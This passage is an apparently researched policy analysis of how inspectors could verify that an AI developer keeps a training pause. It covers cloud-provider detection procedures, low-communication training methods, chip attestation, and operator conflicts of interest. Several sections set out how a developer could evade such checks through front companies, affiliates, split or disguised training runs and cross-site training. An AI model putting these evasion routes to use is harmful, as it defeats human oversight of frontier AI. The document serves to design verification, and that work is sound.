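Using several sites is not suspicious in itself. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre. The paper calls this distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates the work. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator. A developer evading a pause would be doing distributed training, but most of the public evidence about training over slow connections comes from decentralised training.

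### How the detection method works

Seferis and Fist rely on cloud providers' records. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that each provider knows who its customers are and records the chips, duration and network traffic of every job. They also assume that providers report large jobs to one another or to a common body, using identifiers in place of names. Providers currently do this only partially.

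The first procedure examines a single job:

1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is for. If the customer answers "training", the provider labels it as training.
2. Otherwise, the provider compares three quantities with set limits: the total operations the chips could perform, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers.
3. If all three exceed their limits, the provider labels the job "training". If only one or two do, the label is "potentially training". If none does, the provider disregards the job.

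Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations for a single job. They set it at a hundredth of the figure in the executive order because many smaller jobs may be parts of one training run.

The second procedure adds up one customer's flagged jobs, including those at other providers:

1. For each period, it takes the jobs that ran one after another, adds up their operations and divides by the time they took. If the total exceeds 10^26, or the average speed exceeds the speed limit, the customer goes on a list for inspection.
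2. It then finds jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, adds up their operations and applies the same two limits.
3. Finally, it combines both kinds of job and checks the sum again.

The speed limit is the main safeguard against splitting up a training run. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes longer will be out of date. They would set the limit so low that a frontier run below it would take three to four years. Splitting a run into consecutive jobs would then achieve little, since any job fast enough to keep the run on schedule would exceed the limit by itself.

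They also argue that a developer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the computing, speed and bandwidth that training needs. This is convincing for the number of operations but less so for bandwidth, because newer training methods need much less of it.

The paper argues that detection is feasible but reports no experiment. Nobody appears to have run the two procedures on a provider's real records, so their false alarm rate is unknown, though the paper's numbers give some idea of it.

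### Who would exceed the limits

Suppose the speed limit is set so that 10^26 operations would take 3.5 years, or about 1.1 × 10^8 seconds:

10^26 ÷ (1.1 × 10^8) ≈ 9 × 10^17 operations per second

At the H100's peak 8-bit speed, that is about 460 chips. Two and a half racks of GB200s would reach the same speed. The procedure counts the operations chips could perform in theory, so a customer with this many chips would exceed the limit whatever it ran on them. Exceeding either limit is enough to put a company on the inspection list, so one that rented 500 H100s for an hour would be listed. In that hour, the chips could have performed at most 3.6 × 10^21 operations, about one 28,000th of the total the rule is meant to catch.

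Seferis and Fist accept some false alarms because only a few companies can pay for frontier training. But many more can pay for 460 H100s, which cost $5 million to $6 million a year at late-2025 prices, so the list would include drug companies, universities and ordinary start-ups. The executive order set a much higher threshold for reporting a cluster. According to Ansari, it applied above 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

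Raising the limit would spare ordinary customers but allow faster training, as the table shows.

| Speed limit, as H100s at peak speed | Yearly rent for that many | Shortest time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 460 | $5–6 million | 3.5 years |
| 1,000 | $11–14 million | 1.6 years |
| 5,000 | $57–70 million | 117 days |
| 10,000 | $114–140 million | 58 days |

Real runs fall well short of peak speed, so they would take perhaps two and a half times as long, but a customer just below the 5,000-chip limit could still finish well within 18 months. The limit would also have to fall as training methods improve. At the two-thirds yearly drop in computing needs mentioned earlier, 460 H100s would become about 150 after one year.

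A simple fix would be to list only customers that exceed the speed limit and have also performed at least 10^24 operations in total. 460 H100s take about 13 days to perform that many, so the customer that rented them for one hour would no longer be listed, but a laboratory that rented them all year still would be.

The method reveals little about the paused developer's own accounts. OpenAI needs far more than 460 chips just to answer its users, so it would be on the list every day. During a pause, the method would mainly help pick out other customers whose identity an inspector should check.

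### Whose account is it?

The second procedure starts with one customer's identity. If a developer rents from three providers in its own name, the common body can add up all three accounts, provided they carry the same identifier. This could be a company registration number or the legal entity identifier that financial regulators use, and the common body could keep the matching names confidential.

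An account in an affiliate's name is harder to interpret. The procedure may flag the affiliate if its jobs are large enough, but the result doesn't link those jobs to the developer. With several affiliates, the procedure would total each one's jobs separately and might flag none of them.

Ownership checks could link accounts that belong to the same group. "Know your customer" rules require banks to find out who is behind an account. Ansari describes an equivalent for computing, in which the provider verifies the customer's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), its key staff and the purpose of its work. The common body could then add up jobs by owner. If three affiliates each rented 3,000 H100s from different providers, it would count one group with 9,000, and the inspector would know which company to question.

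These checks work best against affiliates that appear in ordinary company records. They would miss a front company whose papers name a false owner. They would also miss an independent partner that trains a model for the developer under contract, because the developer owns no part of it. The provider could ask every large customer whether it is working on someone else's behalf. A false answer would at least give the provider grounds to end that customer's contract.

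Ansari also describes a less intrusive check: each provider keeps a running total of a customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the threshold. The provider doesn't need to see any code or data. But the total covers only one provider, and a customer can spread its work over several providers or countries.

A common body would therefore need reports from almost every provider, and there may be far more providers than Seferis and Fist assume. Perhaps fewer than ten companies can host a whole frontier run, but many more can host 500 or 5,000 chips, and each one that doesn't report leaves a gap in the total. Seferis and Fist think providers might exchange information voluntarily before any law requires it. Reporting to a common body seems safer than direct exchange, because rivals that gave each other lists of their largest customers could breach competition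 law.

Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was not keeping up with the risk. The executive order would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but that requirement was dropped along with the order.

### Why parallel training needs constant traffic

Chips training a model in a single data centre exchange gradients after every step, several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange would take about eight days for a model with 671 billion parameters over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Training would need 235,000 exchanges and so take around 5,000 years.

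Low-communication methods make the exchanges rarer and smaller. The best known, DiLoCo, came from Google DeepMind in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, and then works out how far its parameters have moved:

change at a site = shared model at the start − the site's model after its own steps

The sites average these changes, use the average to update the shared model, and all start again from the updated model. With 500 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo needs about 500 times less traffic, and quality fell only slightly in the tests.

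The sites can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounds each to two bits, and carries much of the remainder over to the next exchange. This makes each exchange more than 146 times smaller. Since the sites communicate only once every 30 steps, total traffic is about 4,400 times smaller than if they sent full gradients at every step.

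However, copies of a model that train apart learn less from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI found from published DiLoCo results that going from one site to eight is equivalent to having 1.5 times less computing. Naively extending that trend to 10,000 sites suggests that training would need six times as much computing as at one site.

### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B was the largest training run of this kind when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026, and no one seems to have reported a larger one since. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at once, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so the usual maximum was about 160 chips. The average was about 17 participants per round.

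Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with 10 billion parameters and up to 112 H100s. These percentages do not account for the learning lost when copies of the model train separately.

The finished model, Covenant-72B, did about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but was behind on several other tests. It was trained on about half as much text, though the comparison is rough because the quality of the text differed.

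Frontier runs are far larger. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

The run used about a thousandth of the computation Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and less than half the total at which Seferis and Fist would flag a single job. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the speed of the network behind the run at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The run's batch sizes and timings imply an average of less than a tenth of that speed, so the real gap was wider.

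Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google used a similar method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across its own data centres in four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, against 198 for conventional training. In tests with real models, average accuracy was 64.1% with this method and 64.4% with conventional training.

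The fuller account, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), compares models of up to 9 billion parameters. The team used thousands of chips and simulated failures among as many as 2.4 million. They also let a run add chips at other locations when these became free and release them later. In the most favorable case, this cut training time by 38% with no clear loss of quality. Such a run has no fixed set of chips for an inspector to find.

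### Will these methods defeat detection?

Seferis and Fist think that detection would still work. They argue that even if the data exchanged were reduced a thousandfold, a frontier run would still exchange a lot of it, at regular intervals. Each part of the run would also have to be large. They concede an exception for training that needs almost no exchange, for example if a developer could train parts of a model separately and merge them at the end. Nobody has shown that this works at the frontier.

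Kryś and colleagues are more worried, concluding that low-communication methods make parallel structuring "significantly more feasible than before", though they are unsure whether anyone will try it. INTELLECT-1 exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, and they expect a developer could disguise such a pattern. An inspector might still notice how much data a cluster exchanges and with which internet addresses, but this would be difficult unless providers shared their records.

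The argument from traffic has weakened since Seferis and Fist made it. They relied on experiments that cut traffic 500-fold, with models of up to a billion parameters. With Covenant-72B's compression, each participant would have sent about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes. For a model ten times larger, each would send about 20 gigabytes, and a busy data centre might send as much in backups. Seferis and Fist also treat any exchange between a training job and the outside world as suspicious, but honest developers now train across several sites.

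Epoch AI believes that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale, but that decentralised projects won't gather enough chips this decade. Decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would take five and a half years to catch up if both trends held. The projects' lack of chips offers little reassurance about a pause, because OpenAI and Anthropic already rent chips on a frontier scale. Epoch AI expects such companies to avoid internet training because they can build more efficient data centres, but a developer willing to cheat on a pause would have a reason to accept the lower efficiency.

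Reinforcement learning is particularly easy to spread out. In INTELLECT-2, a run that further trained an existing model, more than 800 machines generated attempts at tasks and a smaller group updated the model. According to Epoch AI, the generating machines used four times as much computing as the updating ones, and in runs of this type they can work with a version of the model that is several updates old. Most of the computing can therefore happen far from the machines that update the model. However, Kryś and colleagues note that the finished model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, for reasons that are unclear.

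The argument from size has held up better. If a developer divided a hidden run on 100,000 H100-equivalents equally among eight accounts, each account would need 12,500, at a cost of about $140 million to $175 million a year. If the efficiency loss found in DiLoCo applied at this scale, 90 days of training would take 135 days. Splitting the run into smaller parts would attract less attention, but it would lose more efficiency and require more accounts, each with an owner on record. Few customers spend $140 million a year on chips, so a common body could check who owns each of those customers, which it could not do for every customer with 460 H100s.

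## Could the cloud provider, separate buildings or devices on the chips do the inspector's work?

An inspector who asks whether Customer B is a front for OpenAI is prying into a company that made no commitments. The cloud operator already knows who Customer B is, so it could do the checking itself. It could also move the developer into a building with no other customers. Alternatively, devices on the chips and in the data halls could collect some of the evidence, giving the inspector less reason to walk among other customers' machines.

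### Letting the operator check its own customers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that the law should give operators a part in enforcing rules on AI, much as it gives airlines a part in aviation security. Airlines verify passengers' identities, keep records of them and refuse to board people who break certain rules. Operators could treat customers who rent thousands of chips similarly. The table lists the four roles the paper proposes and how far governments had gone towards requiring them by early December 2026.

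| Role | What the operator would do in a pause | What governments had required |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect the developer's models and data, including during a visit | The EU's AI Act puts this duty on the developer of the most capable models, not on the operator |
| Record keeping | Keep a history of which customer used how much computing | The revoked US order of 2023 would have required reports on foreign customers' large training runs |
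| Verifying | Check who owns each large customer and what kind of work it runs | A US rule of November 2026 requires ownership checks at data centres abroad |
| Enforcing | Withhold chips from a customer that breaks the rules | Under the same rule, serving certain customers requires a licence |

The neighbours lose little privacy under this arrangement, because nobody new learns their names. The operator could report only that no large customer in the building has ties to the paused developer, or that one does and needs a closer look. Heim and colleagues think operators could do most of this with records they already keep. They also say operators currently can't establish finer details, such as what data a model was trained on, without reading the customer's code and data.

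The American rule of November 2026 is the nearest thing to a working version. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send such chips to any data centre that will give a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For the H100:

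1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure, about 750 chips. At late-2025 prices, renting that many would cost $9 million to $11 million a year. So a government has decided that it is worth checking who owns customers far smaller than OpenAI.

The rule also addresses some evasions that would trouble an inspector. It adds up capacity across linked data centres that share work. It follows ownership to the ultimate parent company and covers customers that train or provide models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. An operator that takes on a restricted customer after delivery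 must then ask for permission. Much of this text could go into a rule on pauses if "a restricted company" were changed to "the developer that has paused".

The rule doesn't do that job now. It covers chips that leave the United States, so a chip that Nvidia sells to Oracle for use in Texas apparently never triggers it. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems if somebody files a notice, which raises the familiar problem that a frontier run could be labelled as a recommendation model. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the same agency used to advise that renting out computing fell outside its export rules, and that it had asked Congress for the power to change this. The bill to grant that power passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 and stalled in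 the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

Some record-keeping requirements are returning. The November rule requires monthly reports on chips sent to American companies' sites in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, giving the destination, the quantity and the companies involved. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. But the November rule also abolished a scheme that let data centres abroad apply for advance approval to receive chips.

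### What the operator stands to lose

An operator that reports a customer may lose that customer's business. Anthropic apparently brings in about a third of SpaceX's revenue, and Microsoft brings in nearly half of CoreWeave's.

Operators also own shares in the developers they would be checking. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and Amazon agreed in 2023 and 2024 to invest $8 billion in Anthropic. If either developer broke a pause and the news got out, its investors would lose money too.

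Some operators build models that compete with their tenants' models, so an inspector can't assume that operators will be too lenient. SpaceX trains Grok, Google trains Gemini, and Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2024 named OpenAI among its competitors in AI. A rival might welcome a reason to accuse its tenant or prolong the tenant's pause, and it could learn something useful from examining the tenant's work closely. Microsoft has been OpenAI's supplier, shareholder and competitor at once, and it is hard to say which interest would influence it most.

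Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the close ties between operators and AI companies complicate their proposal. They insist that a company that supplies its own computing should have the same duties as one that rents computing to others. That is fair, but at Google one division would then be checking another.

The rent may matter less than it seems to. While chips are scarce, an operator that throws out a cheating developer can let the same chips to somebody else within weeks. When demand is slack, its whole income from those chips is at stake, and only a penalty could outweigh it:

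penalty needed > income from staying silent ÷ chance that somebody finds out

Renting out 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days would bring in roughly $280 million to $350 million. If a false report had a 25% chance of being detected, the penalty would have to exceed $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion to deter it. If an auditor raised the chance to 80%, $350 million to $440 million would be enough. These penalty estimates leave out damage to the operator's reputation, which would lower them, and the value of its shares in the developer, which would raise them.

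How far an audit can be trusted depends largely on who hires the auditor. An operator chooses and pays the accountants who write its SOC 2 report. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring the firms that audited their pollution. For some of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

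An inspection body could do the same for clouds, with a levy on operators to pay the auditors. The auditor would see the other customers' names, as an operator's financial auditor may already do, but the inspector would receive only the findings. The body could also test the operator by renting 1,000 chips through a newly formed company and seeing whether anyone asked who owned it. An operator that expected such tests would have good reason to question its real customers. These measures would not catch an operator that kept two sets of records, so the auditor would still have to compare the records with the machines occasionally.

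### Giving the developer its own building

If an inspector doesn't trust the operator to describe the neighbours, the operator could move them away. In the imaginary hall with 120 racks for the developer, 70 for three neighbours and ten spares, the operator could move the neighbours' jobs to another hall, provided it has enough free chips of the same kind. This would leave the developer alone in the first hall without anyone having to move racks.

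The inspector's work is much simpler if the developer has a hall to itself. The hall's power meter measures only the developer's use, and a network tap on the cables leaving the hall copies only the developer's traffic. A workload classifier can't mistakenly flag another customer, and there are no other customers' nameplates to cover.

The neighbours would suffer an interruption, and some may have chosen that hall because their data was already stored there. The operator would have 80 racks that it could not let to anyone else. At the survey price of $3.30 an hour per chip, they would cost it:

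80 racks × 72 chips × $3.30 × 24 hours ≈ $456,000 a day

It could offer the other 80 racks to the developer, but that would give a paused developer two thirds more chips, which hardly anyone would want. A cheaper option would be to move the developer's racks together over time and build a cage around them, with their own network switches and power meter. It could then keep earning money from the other 80.

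Dedicated space suits research and training better than serving customers. A developer's research and training chips already sit in large blocks on long contracts, so moving them into dedicated space changes little for their users. Chips that serve Claude through Amazon's cloud, or GPT through Microsoft's, are spread over many regions, and some customers insist that their data stay in a particular country. An agreement could reasonably require separate buildings for research and training chips and accept other checks, such as bandwidth limits, for chips that serve customers.

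In practice, some of the largest sites are already used by only one developer each, probably including New Carlisle. But companies have been increasingly mixing tenants at other sites, including Colossus II and Abilene. Rearranging tenants would take longer than OpenAI's eleven-day pause, so a developer would have to separate its chips from other tenants' chips before making any promise.

A developer that meant to cheat would probably use chips outside its own building, and inspecting that building would not reveal them. The developer could partly address this by promising to use no chips outside the listed buildings while the pause lasts. Any job it ran elsewhere would then break the promise, whatever the job did, and other operators would only have to say whether they served the developer. But an operator would still say no if it had unknowingly rented chips to the developer through a front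 company.

### A short list of monitored sites

The draft treaty by Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tries to close that gap by covering everyone's chips. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that monitors could watch. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers. Seven GB200s, about a tenth of a rack, would exceed the limit.

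This would change what an inspector has to prove. At present, 10,000 chips in an unfamiliar building are probably doing lawful work, and the inspector must show that the work is for OpenAI. Under the treaty, the owner would be in breach because nobody was monitoring the chips, and the inspector could establish that without tracing payments, affiliates or contractors.

The burden would fall on thousands of organisations that have nothing to do with frontier models. A university department with three servers would have to move them to a declared site or accept monitoring where they were. Moving everyone's chips to a short list of sites would also put more unrelated organisations in the same building, rather than separating them, and the monitors would have to watch them all. MIRI accepts such intrusion because it believes the alternative could be human extinction. A developer making a voluntary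 promise for a few weeks could not impose that intrusion on anyone.

Even then, undeclared clusters would remain a problem, because banning them wouldn't reveal where they are. The treaty would help with the search, because an inspector who came across such a cluster would have no innocent explanations to rule out. But the treaty is only a proposal so far, and it would take years to put in place.

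### Chips that identify themselves

Anyone can copy a serial number from a sticker. Copying a secret key from inside a chip is much harder, and recent Nvidia chips use such a key to identify themselves. The process is called attestation:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate that lets others recognise its signature.
2. Software on the server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, which the chip signs with its key.
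3. A checking service tests the signature and compares the measurements with reference values from the manufacturer.
4. The service returns a pass or a fail.

Nvidia offers this in Fleet Intelligence, a free program that owners, operators and cloud tenants can install to monitor their chips. It runs the check daily or on demand. It can attest chips of the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It cannot attest older Hopper chips such as the H100, but it does report their temperature, power and activity. Fleet Intelligence does not cover Anthropic's TPUs and Trainium chips.

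For the developer's 120 racks, 8,640 different valid signatures would confirm the number of chips without a physical inspection. The inspector could request them every hour instead of once a visit, without disturbing the facility's other tenants. Each request would include a new random number so that nobody could replay an old answer.

However, a chip that nobody has enrolled sends nothing, so attestation can confirm the chips on a list but can't reveal any that are missing from it. To account for a whole building, the operator would also have to enrol the neighbours' chips. Nvidia's program collects readings on how hard each chip is working, which a neighbour might not want to share with Nvidia or an inspector. A version that sent only the signature would be enough to count the chips.

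Location is harder to establish than identity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's software estimates where a chip is from its readings and from delays on the network. The physics behind the delays is simple. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server sends a challenge and gets the signed reply back after two thousandths of a second, the chip can't be more than 200 kilometres away:

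greatest distance = (200 km per millisecond × 2 milliseconds) ÷ 2 = 200 km

An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the signal travel faster. Cables take detours and equipment adds delays, so the true distance is usually well below this limit.

That precision is enough to tell Texas from Singapore, which is nearly all customs officers want to know. An inspector of a shared hall needs to know which side of an aisle a chip is on and who is using it. If the operator reassigned a rack from OpenAI to Customer B, the chips in it would still give the same signatures from the same place. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) makes a related point about exports, that a chip's physical position doesn't establish who benefits from its computing power.

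Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it owns the checking service and earns its money by selling chips to the companies it would be checking. Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, has been under investigation in two countries on suspicion of diverting chips to China, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the relationship by saying that his company had "counted every one" of its chips there. He may be right, but an investigator would want to count them independently. Nvidia has already published the code of the program that collects the evidence, which is part of the remedy. An inspection body could also run its own checking service, using Nvidia's certificates and reference values, but it would still have to trust that Nvidia had put the keys in the chips honestly.

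### What Nvidia and Congress had done by December 2026

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a tool for managing data centres and made it generally available in May 2026. In November, Southeast Asian cloud companies reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the program, so that they could "verify the identity and location of their products" for American export auditors (quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*). Nvidia also said it would keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery.

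The program covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs at that point, about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's count. Nvidia gave no timetable, according to TecnoAndroid, and disclosed no penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. CoreWeave, Crusoe and the other American neoclouds that supply frontier developers don't have to install it.

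The US Congress was close to requiring a check of this kind. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of chips to China, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to none in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, but did not oblige companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. Either on-site audits or signals from the chip that show its location would count as a mechanism.

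In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's announcement two and a half weeks later makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, at least for rough locations.

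By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to keep it in the final version. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

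The act would still do little for an inspector in Texas, since it covers only chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could remove chips before the auditors came. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound. It applies to pauses as well, and a training job is far easier to move than a chip.

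### Counting operations inside the chip

An inspector would learn much more from a chip that counted its own operations than from one that reported only its identity and location. Ansari describes three ways to build such a chip.

The cheapest on-chip design adapts the performance counters that Nvidia's H100 already has, but engineers built these to find faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware. Another design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance of computing that runs down with use, and it needs a new licence to continue. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The last design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. Nobody has published how much that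 would slow the chip down.

A meter of this kind could show that a rack performed more operations than its declared work needed, even if the rack was in Customer B's name, but not whose operations they were. Ansari found no working prototypes. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips in use had the meters. The meters will therefore not be ready for any pause in the next few years.

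### Seals, cameras and door records

Attestation wouldn't reveal that a technician had run a new cable to the next row. Nuclear inspectors deal with such changes by sealing equipment and leaving cameras behind. One of their seals is a loop of optical fibre that passes through a door or lid. Closing the loop cuts some strands at random, which leaves a pattern of light that the inspector photographs. If somebody replaces the loop, the pattern won't match. The cameras sit in sealed cases and sign each picture, so nobody can substitute an old one.

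An inspector could seal unused network ports and the panels where cables leave the developer's area. Sealing the racks would be a nuisance, because every repair would break a seal and the operator would have to match each broken seal with a repair order and the footage from that hour.

The door badge system could keep a record that outsiders can check. Each time somebody uses a badge, the system would add an entry containing a fingerprint of the previous entry. It would regularly send the latest fingerprint to the inspection body, so if anyone later deleted an entry, the fingerprints would no longer match. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already submit them to public logs built on this principle. The log can't show who followed a colleague through an open door, which is one reason to have a camera there as well.

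Ansari argues that devices like these need only be tamper-evident. A determined owner with months of access can probably break into any device, but the inspector only needs to find out that it happened. That standard is easier to meet, and the parts are ordinary products that an operator could install within weeks. Nobody appears to have tried such devices at an AI data centre to verify a pause.

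A technician may break a seal by accident. An inspector who treated every broken seal as cheating would soon end the agreement, but the seals won't deter anyone if the operator can always blame an accident. The parties would have to agree in advance how to respond to an unexplained break, perhaps with an immediate count of the racks behind the seal. The seals and cameras wouldn't detect the operator reassigning chips in software, so they can only supplement its assignment records.

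### Which tasks each option helps with

The table compares the options on the inspector's three tasks. It assumes that the equipment works as its designers intend.

| Option | Finding every site | Checking the developer's share | Ruling out work in another name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from the operator, checked by an auditor it did not choose | Covers that operator's sites only | Shows which chips the developer had and for how long | Strong against known affiliates; weak if the operator is helping to cheat |
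| Separate halls or buildings | No help | Strong, since every meter and cable belongs to one customer | No help unless the developer also promises to use nothing else |
| A short list of monitored sites for everybody | Makes an unlisted cluster a breach, but does not find it | Depends on the monitoring | Strong inside the listed sites; no help outside them |
| Chip identity and location | Gives the rough position of enrolled chips | Confirms the number and type | No help, because a new user leaves both unchanged |
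| Meters inside the chips (not yet built) | No help | Would show more computing than the developer declared | Would reveal extra computing on metered chips, but not who was behind it |
| Seals, cameras and door records | No help | Show whether anyone moved or rewired equipment | Catch moved racks and new cables; miss changes made in software |
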